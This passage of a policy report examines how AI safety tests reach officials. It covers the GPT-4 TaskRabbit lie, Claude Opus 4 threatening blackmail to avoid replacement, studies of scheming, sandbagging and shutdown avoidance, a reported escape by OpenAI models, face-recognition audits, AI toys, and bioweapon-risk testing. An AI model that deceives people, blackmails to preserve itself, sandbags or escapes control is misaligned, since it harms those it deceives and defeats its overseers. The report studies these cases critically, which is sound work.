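*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) lists details that people often leave out when they repeat the TaskRabbit story. A researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which GPT-4 could not do. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, add that without the prompts and transcript, nobody can tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

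Early coverage gave the model a larger role. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* reported that ChatGPT had "contracted a Taskrabbit". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* reversed the roles by describing the model as posing as a blind worker on the site. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had "actively deceived" a real person, but also warned that OpenAI had published only the broad outline of the experiment. A reporter with only that outline could not have known what the researcher did, so much of the problem was in the source, as it was with the health stories that Sumner and colleagues studied.

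Sources even disagree about how much documentation of the test is public. Summerfield and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the prompts and transcript were not public. The newsletter post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* describes a six-page ARC document about the test. The post's writer found the document through a link in another ARC report. An account of who did what in such a famous test should be easier to find.

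The simplified story lasted. Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* gives the test a few lines, including the claim that the model "was able to hire a human", according to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, another post in the same newsletter. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the test as *Incident 498* and classifies it as a case of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. That classification is doubtful, because a researcher had suggested the plan. But an analyst counting such incidents for a minister would still include this staged test as evidence of an AI system pursuing its own goals.

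When asked a direct question in the test, GPT-4 did produce a plausible lie that helped with the task. The headline "AI model lies to hired worker in test that researchers helped carry out" would have been accurate, and people would probably still have read it.

### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes a test in which Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the replacement shared the model's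 values.

This scenario took up a small part of the 120-page card. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison called the scenario one of the card's most entertaining details and was not surprised that it attracted so much media attention.

Semafor's headline, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), made it clear that the scenario was staged. Four other outlets mentioned this only below the headline: eWeek, Fortune (*Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, Nolan, 2025), Axios (*Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, 2025), and Ynetnews (*Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*). The Ynetnews headline also replaced the fictional engineer with the model's creators, which makes the threat sound as if it was aimed at real people at Anthropic.

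The journalists mentioned the fictional setting somewhere in all five stories, though five stories are not a representative sample. That detail was lost mostly in the headlines. Adams and colleagues note that headlines are usually written by sub-editors, who are one step further from the source than the reporter. The Hindustan Times headline about the GAO tests had the same problem. A busy official who sees only the headlines could easily believe that an AI model had blackmailed an employee of the company that built it.

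In June Anthropic published a follow-up study of 16 models from several developers. Fortune covered it under the headline *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). The 96% was the highest rate, so readers can't tell from the headline what a typical model did. It also applies only to a scenario built to produce the behaviour. According to Summerfield and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the study's supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The 96% therefore doesn't show how often an AI assistant in an ordinary office would threaten anyone.

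Some coverage stayed closer to what the study could support. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* described the scenarios as simulated and quoted the researchers' advice to be cautious about giving current models sensitive information with little human oversight. An official could act on that advice without believing that models have a desire to survive.

Peter Salib described the June study to legal and policy readers in a commentary for Lawfare. He mentioned the simulations at the start, but then wrote that essentially every model tested was "willing to attempt" blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder to avoid replacement. "Willing" suggests a settled inclination, which a staged scenario cannot establish. The study had already used the word. Summerfield and colleagues quote it as describing models "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful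 actions in pursuit of their goals".

It is unclear whether any legislator or minister cited the TaskRabbit test or the blackmail scenarios, so the evidence for their influence is limited to press coverage and commentary. People inside a government testing body did know of both findings, and used them as examples of weak evidence in a paper by Summerfield and colleagues.

### Lessons from a chimp

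The title *Lessons from a Chimp* refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who hoped to show that his own chimpanzee could learn language, recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers had been unknowingly cueing the answers. His results led funders to withdraw from the field.

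Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on *scheming*, a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. They object that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition, that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that researchers use language that overstates their findings. They argue that better evidence is needed because the danger could be serious, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible.

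Their example of a weak control is a study of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. For comparison, they told it to answer correctly, and it did that too. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the model was only following instructions, which would worry governments much less.

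In a second example, models received conflicting orders to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. When a model sometimes carried on with the task, researchers described it as avoiding shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If the model wavered just as much over desserts, its wavering in the shutdown test would be weak evidence of self-preservation.

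Researchers who run these tests accept much of the criticism, especially the need for better controls when estimating how likely a model is to misbehave. But they defend using single examples to test a developer's claim that its model always follows its rules, because one staged failure disproves that claim without a control group. They also object to the suggestion that the blackmail study hid its staging in supplementary material, because they had presented it as a stress test from the start. And they doubt they can always predict which detail of a long report the press will seize on.

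Defenders of single examples are right that one case can show a failure is possible. But readers who see a 96% rate in a headline may conclude that the failure is common, and critics are right to demand controls for that claim. It would help if researchers published, next to the rate, the result of a version of the scenario that gives the model an easy, honest alternative, such as appealing to the engineer's manager.

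The two sides disagree more about words that describe mental states. In one study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that sorting transcripts is a different ability from recognising one's own situation. A program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being inclined to violence.

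Defenders of this language answer that papers would be much harder for ordinary readers to follow without it. They add that deception can't be defined without referring to beliefs, since a liar has to believe something other than what they say. They accept the actor comparison but draw the opposite conclusion from it, because most users deal with only one character, the default assistant, and how that character tends to behave matters whatever lies behind it.

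The point about deception is a good one, because nobody can distinguish a lie from an error without some account of what the model represents as true. GPT-4's written plan to invent an excuse is evidence that its answer to the TaskRabbit worker was more than a mistake, although such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The point about readability is weaker. "The model wrote an email threatening to reveal the affair" is a narrower claim than "the model was willing to blackmail him" and is just as easy to understand.

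Going by Hou and colleagues' experiment, the choice of verb may matter less to the public than either side thinks.

The press also covered the criticism. QOSHE's *Is AI really plotting against us?* (2025), a copy of a Vox article, presented the paper as casting doubt on scary claims but said plainly that the researchers were not dismissing the risk. The paper stated this qualification prominently, which probably made it easier for the journalist to keep.

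### Developers as sources

Journalists learned of the May blackmail result from Anthropic when it launched Opus 4. The Axios article reported the blackmail alongside Anthropic's view that the model was powerful enough to be its first at the third level of its four-level risk scale. People worried about AI could read this as a warning, but it could also attract companies looking for the most capable model.

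By testing 16 models in the June study, Anthropic gave officials evidence that the behaviour was not limited to one company. This also let Anthropic share the embarrassment with its competitors, and Willison noticed the company emphasising that the problem was not unique to its models.

After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, some of Casey Newton's readers at Platformer dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt. In *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this ridiculous, noting that OpenAI lost control of its models, took days to notice and had to deal with law enforcement. He takes more seriously the idea that OpenAI might present a security failure as proof of how capable its models are, but he doubts that the benefit would outweigh the damage of having a model it can't control.

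His argument works well for a real attack, which was damaging to admit, because a damaging admission is better evidence of candour than a harmless one. It is less convincing for a staged test like the blackmail scenario, in which nobody got hurt and the model seemed resourceful. Even an honest company can exaggerate what a failure shows about its product's abilities.

The Cardiff studies found that exaggeration did not clearly increase the amount of coverage. But a developer may care more about whether the coverage makes its model sound powerful, which the studies did not measure. A researcher could test this by giving business customers descriptions of the same model, some with an alarming test result and some without, and asking how much they would pay for it.

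Journalists also can't determine a company's motives from its system card, so it is more useful to ask what the company would have published if the result had been dull. A developer could answer this in advance by listing the tests it will run and committing to publish all the results, much as UK AISI drafts its main claims before testing begins. Readers could then check whether the company also reported the hacking tests its model failed and the scenarios in which the model didn't threaten anyone.

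## Company changes after public audits

A company may not fix a flaw even if the press covers it widely. To find out whether it has, someone has to test the product again after the company has had time to respond. Researchers did this with face-analysis software in 2018, and consumer advocates did it less rigorously with AI toys in 2026.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold the programs to developers, who could build them into their own products.

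A program could do badly on darker faces and still score well on existing collections of test photographs, because about 80% of the people in one collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". The table shows the programs' error rates for each group in April and May 2017.

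| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that reported only overall accuracy could have claimed between 88% and 94%.

The researchers analyzed South Africa separately because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained part of the gap. The South African portraits were sharp, and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but it got 23.8% of darker women wrong.

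Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not fully independent of the companies it named. However, the paper reported Microsoft's errors in as much detail as its competitors'.

### Notice, publication and retest

The researchers followed *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a computer security procedure in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it a limited time to respond and then publishes. On 19 December 2017, they sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ the paper, with the company names removed, and its release date. The New York Times covered the study and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented it at a conference two weeks later. Buolamwini also presented IBM's updated results when the study came out, so the public learned of the flaw and one company's response at the same time.

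IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions on 21 August 2018. No company had received the photographs in the meantime. They also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and a small firm, Kairos.

| Share of faces wrong | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
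|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

On photographs of about 271 darker-skinned women, Microsoft's program went from about 56 mistakes to 4, Face++'s from 93 to 11, and IBM's from 94 to 46.

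IBM had reported that the new version got only 3.46% of darker women wrong on its own copy of the test, about a fifth of the rate that Raji and Buolamwini measured. But IBM counted only guesses in which its program was at least 99% confident, which leaves out many of the hard cases. Both figures can be correct, but a developer whose product needs an answer for every face would care about the higher one. A company that retests its own product, as OpenAI did after the GAO audit, can choose conditions that suit it.

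### How much of the improvement the audit caused

The repeat audit is stronger evidence than an account of one company fixing a product after a bad headline. Outsiders measured the improvement, and they used the same photographs both times, so an easier test can't explain it. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. In August 2018, the two companies that the first audit had not named also made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than any of the three it had named.

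But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's program misclassified half of all darker women that year, it later improved by about 19 percentage points without being named, roughly as much as Microsoft's. If it misclassified 31%, it didn't improve at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

The researchers also did not choose Kairos and Amazon at random. They picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first study, and Amazon because it promoted its face recognition to police. Kairos had therefore heard the same criticism as the companies named in that study and may have acted on it. It also made about 61 mistakes on darker-skinned women, not far from IBM's 46.

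IBM's and Microsoft's announcements are better evidence that the companies were responding to the audit than the pattern of improvement is. Errors on darker women fell by the most percentage points. A targeted fix could explain this, but so could a general upgrade, because the programs had made hardly any mistakes on lighter men. IBM cut its errors on all faces by about 64%, but its errors on darker women by only 51%.

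The audit probably sped up the repairs, at least at those two companies. It is unclear which part of it worked: the private warning with a deadline, the bad publicity that followed, or each company's knowledge that its competitors were in the same position. The researchers suspect that naming several competitors at once mattered because no company wants to be the last to fix a flaw. Microsoft and Face++ did release their updates one day apart, but that could be a coincidence.

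The flaw was also easy for a company to agree to fix. The main remedy seems to have been adding more varied photographs to the training data, and the new versions were both fairer and more accurate overall. A company asked to make its chatbot refuse more requests, however, may lose customers by complying.

These fixes had limits. A 2019 NIST study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. IBM also created a new problem when it tried to diversify its data by building a collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not consented.

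### The ACLU's test on members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, by comparing photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%, with people who had been arrested.

People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with one in 25 other members.

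The ACLU's choice to test the software on lawmakers was politically clever. A lawmaker who reads that software confused them with a suspect can easily imagine what the same mistake would mean for a constituent. Cash and colleagues would call this salience. Using lawmakers did not make the test more realistic, though, because police search with their own photographs, which may be much worse than official portraits.

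Amazon objected to the ACLU's settings. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the customer can change. The ACLU had used the default of 80%, while Amazon said that police should use at least 95%, a figure it later raised to 99%. Amazon also said that it got no false matches when it ran a similar comparison at 99% with a larger set of photographs. The ACLU replied that police could just as easily use the default.

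The ACLU tested the software at its default threshold, while Amazon tested it at the threshold it recommends to customers. An official deciding whether police should have the software needs to know which threshold police departments actually use, and neither test measured that. At a higher threshold, the software will also miss more true matches.

The size of the search also matters. Comparing 535 people with 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches amount to about two per million. Even an error rate that low can produce a false match for one person in 20 if the database is large enough.

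Several of the members of Congress whom Rekognition had misidentified soon wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to ask about the software's accuracy and its use by police. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters to three federal agencies, and Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling face recognition to police also cited it. These letters are good evidence that people in power knew of the findings, but Amazon kept selling the software to police.

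In June 2020, almost two years after the ACLU's test and during nationwide protests against police violence, Amazon announced a pause of at least a year on police use of its face recognition. IBM left the face-recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law governing it. All three companies acted within days of each other after years of selling the technology, so the protests best explain the timing.

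The audits may still have influenced what the companies did. Protests over policing could have led to many other demands, but by 2020 critics of face recognition had published error rates, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had restricted the technology. Kingdon's theory predicts this sequence, in which people already know about a problem and have a proposal ready when politics changes. The timing can't show whether the companies would have acted without the audits.

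### AI toys in 2025

In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, covered toys with built-in chatbots for the first time in its annual report on dangerous toys. PIRG tested four of these toys, according to The Independent's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, performed worst. It explained how to find knives and light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes. In a passage reprinted by FlowingData (2025), PIRG wrote that the toys' safeguards varied and could "break down entirely".

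OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models soon afterwards, Landymore reported in *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*. FoloToy suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit, according to PIRG in The Daily Signal's *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (2025). Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* later reported that FoloToy had resumed selling its AI teddy bear.

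OpenAI could act quickly because it already banned using its models to endanger or sexualise minors and could enforce the ban by closing an account. But Landymore found other bears on Amazon whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, including one from the brand Ebloma, and OpenAI did not say whether it had checked them. Nobody had shown that those bears were unsafe, so OpenAI may have had no grounds to block them. Still, this suggests that a company may deal with the product that was reported on and leave similar ones alone.

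In a reply to PIRG printed in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, the Toy Association, the industry's trade group, said that responsible companies comply with more than 100 federal safety standards and blamed the problem on "rogue companies".

### The 2026 retests

In November 2026 PIRG reported on seven AI toys, including some it had tested before. Two of them, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, gave sexually explicit information and instructions for finding dangerous household objects, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. Infobae's *Amazon retira juguetes con IA debido a los riesgos de seguridad* (2026) adds that the sexual detail came in long conversations with the right prompting, so a child might be less likely to encounter it than the headlines imply.

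In 2025, PIRG's testers got the Alilo bunny, an AI toy, to discuss sexual practices in detail, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*. Although the product had been publicly named, it was still on sale at Amazon, Walmart and Macy's a year later, and it failed again.

The Miko 3, a robot for children aged five to ten, did better. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that researchers found it less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation, and that parents could now switch its chatbot off completely. TechRadar's *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* describes the off switch as an attempt to satisfy critics. It is therefore plausible that PIRG influenced the change, but many other groups were criticising AI toys by then.

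These retests are much weaker evidence than the second face-analysis audit. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and the company running it can replace the underlying model without changing the toy. A toy for three-year-olds shouldn't discuss fetishes even once, but a useful comparison would need the same prompts and a count of how many conversations went wrong each year.

### Why Amazon changed its rules

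Events moved quickly in the weeks before Amazon acted.

- **Mid-November 2026:** NBC News reported that a plush cat made by Contixo had described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Amazon, Walmart, Target and Macy's withdrew it.
- **20 November:** PIRG announced that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had suspended sales of the Alilo bunny, and that Amazon and Walmart had done the same with the GoLabs panda.
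- **23 November:** More than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling toys with chatbots, as Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, announced for the advocacy group that led the campaign.
- **24 November:** New York's governor signed a five-year ban on selling such toys for children aged 12 and under.
- **2 December:** The campaigners announced that Amazon was removing most AI toys for children. Amazon said that sellers would need approval in advance.

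Amazon said in a public statement that it was "committed to the safety of children and families", that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", and that it supported the industry's efforts on safeguards. Giella, TechRadar and WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) all quote the statement, which does not cite any test or mention PIRG or NBC.

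Others offered explanations for Amazon's decision. Infobae says NBC's tests triggered it. WPXI credits several media investigations, including one by its sister station WSB-TV. Rachel Franz, a director at the group leading the campaign, told Giella that Amazon had responded to the coalition's letter and PIRG's report. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement in which she presented the decision as proof of the power of parents and activists. Each explanation is plausible, but most of the people offering them had an interest in taking the credit.

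State bans are another possible explanation. California had passed a four-year ban on certain AI companion toys that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York's follows on 22 February, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation per day. A national retailer may prefer one nationwide rule over separate listings for two large states. But the bans can't be the whole explanation, because eBay faced the same laws, tests and letter and had not taken the same step by early December.

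The earlier withdrawals are better evidence that testing mattered. Several retailers stopped selling the same few toys within days of reports about them, while many similar toys stayed on sale. New state laws or general worry about AI would not explain why the retailers picked those products.

Amazon's broader rule followed the test results less closely. Amazon removed Miko's toys, although PIRG had noted improvements in the Miko 3 and Miko says PIRG's report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. Amazon also removed Ebloma's toys, which OpenAI's action against FoloToy had not affected a year earlier. A category-wide rule can cover products that nobody has tested, but it may also give toymakers less reason to improve if it removes good and bad toys alike.

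That depends on how Amazon decides which toys may return. The requirements include a review, content filters, parental controls and a way to delete a child's data, according to Infobae's *Amazon retiró de su tienda los juguetes con IA para niños* (2026). Amazon already had a similar approval process for products such as fire extinguishers, tyres and life jackets, so it could extend an existing routine, like the American cities that already sent letters. But Amazon has not explained how it will test the toys, and Franz said a few had "slipped through the cracks".

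### Letters and legislation on AI toys

Federal politicians responded mostly with letters. In December 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to six toymakers, including FoloToy, Mattel and Miko (Fairplay, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* records a request for the Consumer Product Safety Commission to act. In March 2026, another letter, published by Senator Duckworth's office (2026), urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive marketing and noted that an Amazon search for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 results.

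California and New York went further and passed bans on chatbots in toys. Pennsylvania legislators proposed a three-year ban, and a federal bill would also prohibit them. The bans followed a year of alarming test results, but other groups besides PIRG had also warned about AI toys. Common Sense Media (2026), which advises families on technology, had recommended in January that no child aged five or under have one. Campaigners also worried about privacy and emotional dependence, which would justify a ban even if the toys never mentioned dangerous objects such as knives.

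### What the three cases have in common

| | Gender Shades | ACLU test | AI toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Three competing companies | One company | Individual toys and their makers |
| Retest | Same photographs, by outsiders | Amazon's own test, at a different threshold | Some of the same toys, a year later |
| Cost of the fix | Low, with better accuracy overall | A higher threshold misses true matches, and a ban loses police customers | Low for a large retailer, possibly high for a toymaker |
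| Who could act | The companies that made the software | Amazon, police departments and lawmakers | OpenAI, retailers and state governments |

Cost explains why the responses differed better than naming does, since all three audits named products. Microsoft could fix its software and sell a better product, and Amazon lost little by dropping a teddy bear. Ending police sales meant giving up a whole group of customers, and Amazon did that only under much greater political pressure.

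The toys also depended on several companies besides their makers to reach children. When Alilo's bunny stayed unsafe, three retailers could still remove it. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy even if the toymaker did not agree that anything was wrong. Police departments could likewise have dropped face recognition, but they were the customers who wanted it.

Three well-known cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest steps for a team that has found a flaw in a ministry's chatbot. The team should identify the model's supplier and the official in charge of the contract, and send both the result before publication. It should also keep its exact prompts and test a few competing chatbots at the same time, including some it does not plan to name. If the ministry's chatbot improves, the team could then compare its progress with that of the competitors. Raji and Buolamwini could not make this comparison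 for Amazon and Kairos.

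## Biological-weapon tests presented to governments

Researchers who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have to withhold much of what they find, so officials depend on the researchers' own summaries and demonstrations. Several findings, some alarming and some reassuring, reached the US government between 2022 and 2026. Over the same period, the government adopted rules on the subject, revoked them and revived some of them.

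### A drug-design model run in reverse

In 2021 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American AI drug-discovery company, how someone might misuse its technology. The conference assesses whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, published an account with Fabio Urbina and two co-authors in March 2022, which he reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They wrote that they had never thought about misuse before.

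The company's model normally generates molecules that might treat a disease and are unlikely to be toxic. Urbina's team made it favour toxic ones. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The model predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the study showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, not that the molecules were poisonous. That distinction soon got lost. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) introduced a podcast with two of the researchers by stating that the model could design thousands of weapons at least as toxic as VX, omitting the word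 "predicted". Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) used the term "bioweapons" in its text, although VX is a chemical. The researchers had encouraged this slightly by using the term "biochemical weapons".

Officials responded quickly. Ekins lists contact with White House science and national security staff in the month of publication. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and received an invitation from the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency contacted him in August, and the FBI telephoned. Ekins is one of the study's authors, and his list covers meetings and invitations, not decisions. But it shows that officials will seek out a finding even when they can't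 read its method. The Spiez laboratory had vetted the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed some of its details.

Some readers thought officials had little to worry about. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". An attacker who wants a nerve agent can choose an existing one, but still has to make it.

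### A black box at the White House

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a black box holding a dozen test tubes to a briefing in the office building next to the West Wing. The tubes contained ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). A chatbot had supplied the recipe. In Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), the reporter Riley Griffin described interviews with several people who had attended the briefing.

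Anthropic hired Rocco Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, to test its chatbot Claude, and his team spent more than 150 hours on it. Casagrande later described to a Senate forum how the firm tested leading models (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, 2023). His staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need and asked each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once and some critical ones nearly every time.

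Gryphon also tested versions that imitated the models of several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. This comparison was the strongest evidence in the work because it used the same questions for each model and showed that the risk was rising. Outsiders could not check the details. Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

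The test tubes showed clearly that a person could get hold of the DNA. Sellers of synthetic DNA vary in how carefully they check their customers, and Griffin's sources told her that a chatbot could help a buyer get around the checks. But the tubes couldn't show how often the chatbot was wrong or whether a search engine would have been as useful, and they didn't show that a beginner could turn the contents into a virus.

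It is also unclear whose demonstration it was. Dance reports in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got instructions from OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, filled test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. This seems to be the same box. If so, the tubes did not come from the 150 hours of tests on Claude, and the person who followed the chatbot's instructions was a leading expert. An official at the meeting could easily have come away believing that Claude had guided a layman.

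Casagrande called the box a stunt. No experiment has isolated the effect of such demonstrations, so it is hard to tell how much the box added to the findings he presented.

### The link to the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) explains that the order required developers of the most advanced models to test whether anyone could use them to make biological weapons and to report the results to the government, though not to the public. The order also required an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk, according to *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024). CSET notes that it also required screening of synthetic DNA orders for federally funded research.

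The order may be connected to the briefing, which took place six months earlier. Griffin judged from her reporting that these early briefings were the beginning of a "massive undertaking by government" on biological risk. The screening requirement is stronger evidence of a connection than the timing, because it addresses the weakness that the box demonstrated. A general worry about AI would not lead so directly to a rule about DNA suppliers.

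But others had raised the subject before Casagrande. White House staff had been in touch with Ekins a year before the briefing. *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security* (2024) records that Biden had signed an order on safe and secure biotechnology in September 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic had also made biological threats a priority for everyone in the White House. Mouton and colleagues list other public warnings from 2023, including OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive.

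The briefing therefore probably made officials more concerned and may have helped get the screening requirement into the order. Drafts of the order, or internal memos from before and after April 2023, could show whether the provisions were already planned.

In October 2024, a national security memorandum from President Biden gave federal agencies 210 days to produce a roadmap for classified tests of whether AI models could worsen biological threats (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The roadmap had to include safeguards to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The deadline fell in May 2025, after Biden had left office.

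### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office, which ended the duty to report test results under it. But his Executive Order 14292 renewed the screening condition on federal research money, and his AI action plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The centre had recommended that provision, so testers were not the only people promoting it.

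The condition then stalled. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the administration cast doubt on the 2024 policy on how DNA suppliers should screen orders, and that a revision due in August 2025 had still not appeared a year later. About 30 people had worked on biological security at the White House by the end of Biden's term, but at times under Trump nobody there worked solely on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the White House removed the whole staff of its pandemic preparedness office and revived the office only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026.

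A briefing persuades the people who attend it, and many of those who saw the box may have left government by then. A law would have depended less on who was in office. Nine days after Biden signed the order, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre urged Congress to build on it. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject in December 2025, at which Pannu testified (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that advocates were still writing letters in favour of DNA screening in June 2026.

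### RAND's planning exercise

Casagrande's tests had no comparison with the internet, but those run by Mouton and colleagues at the think tank RAND did. They gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan a fictional biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Three extra teams with less relevant experience all had chatbots.

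Four biologists and four security experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws) for its biology and again for its operations. RAND combined the two scores into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3 by this formula, compared with 5 for an ordinary average. The lower figure makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

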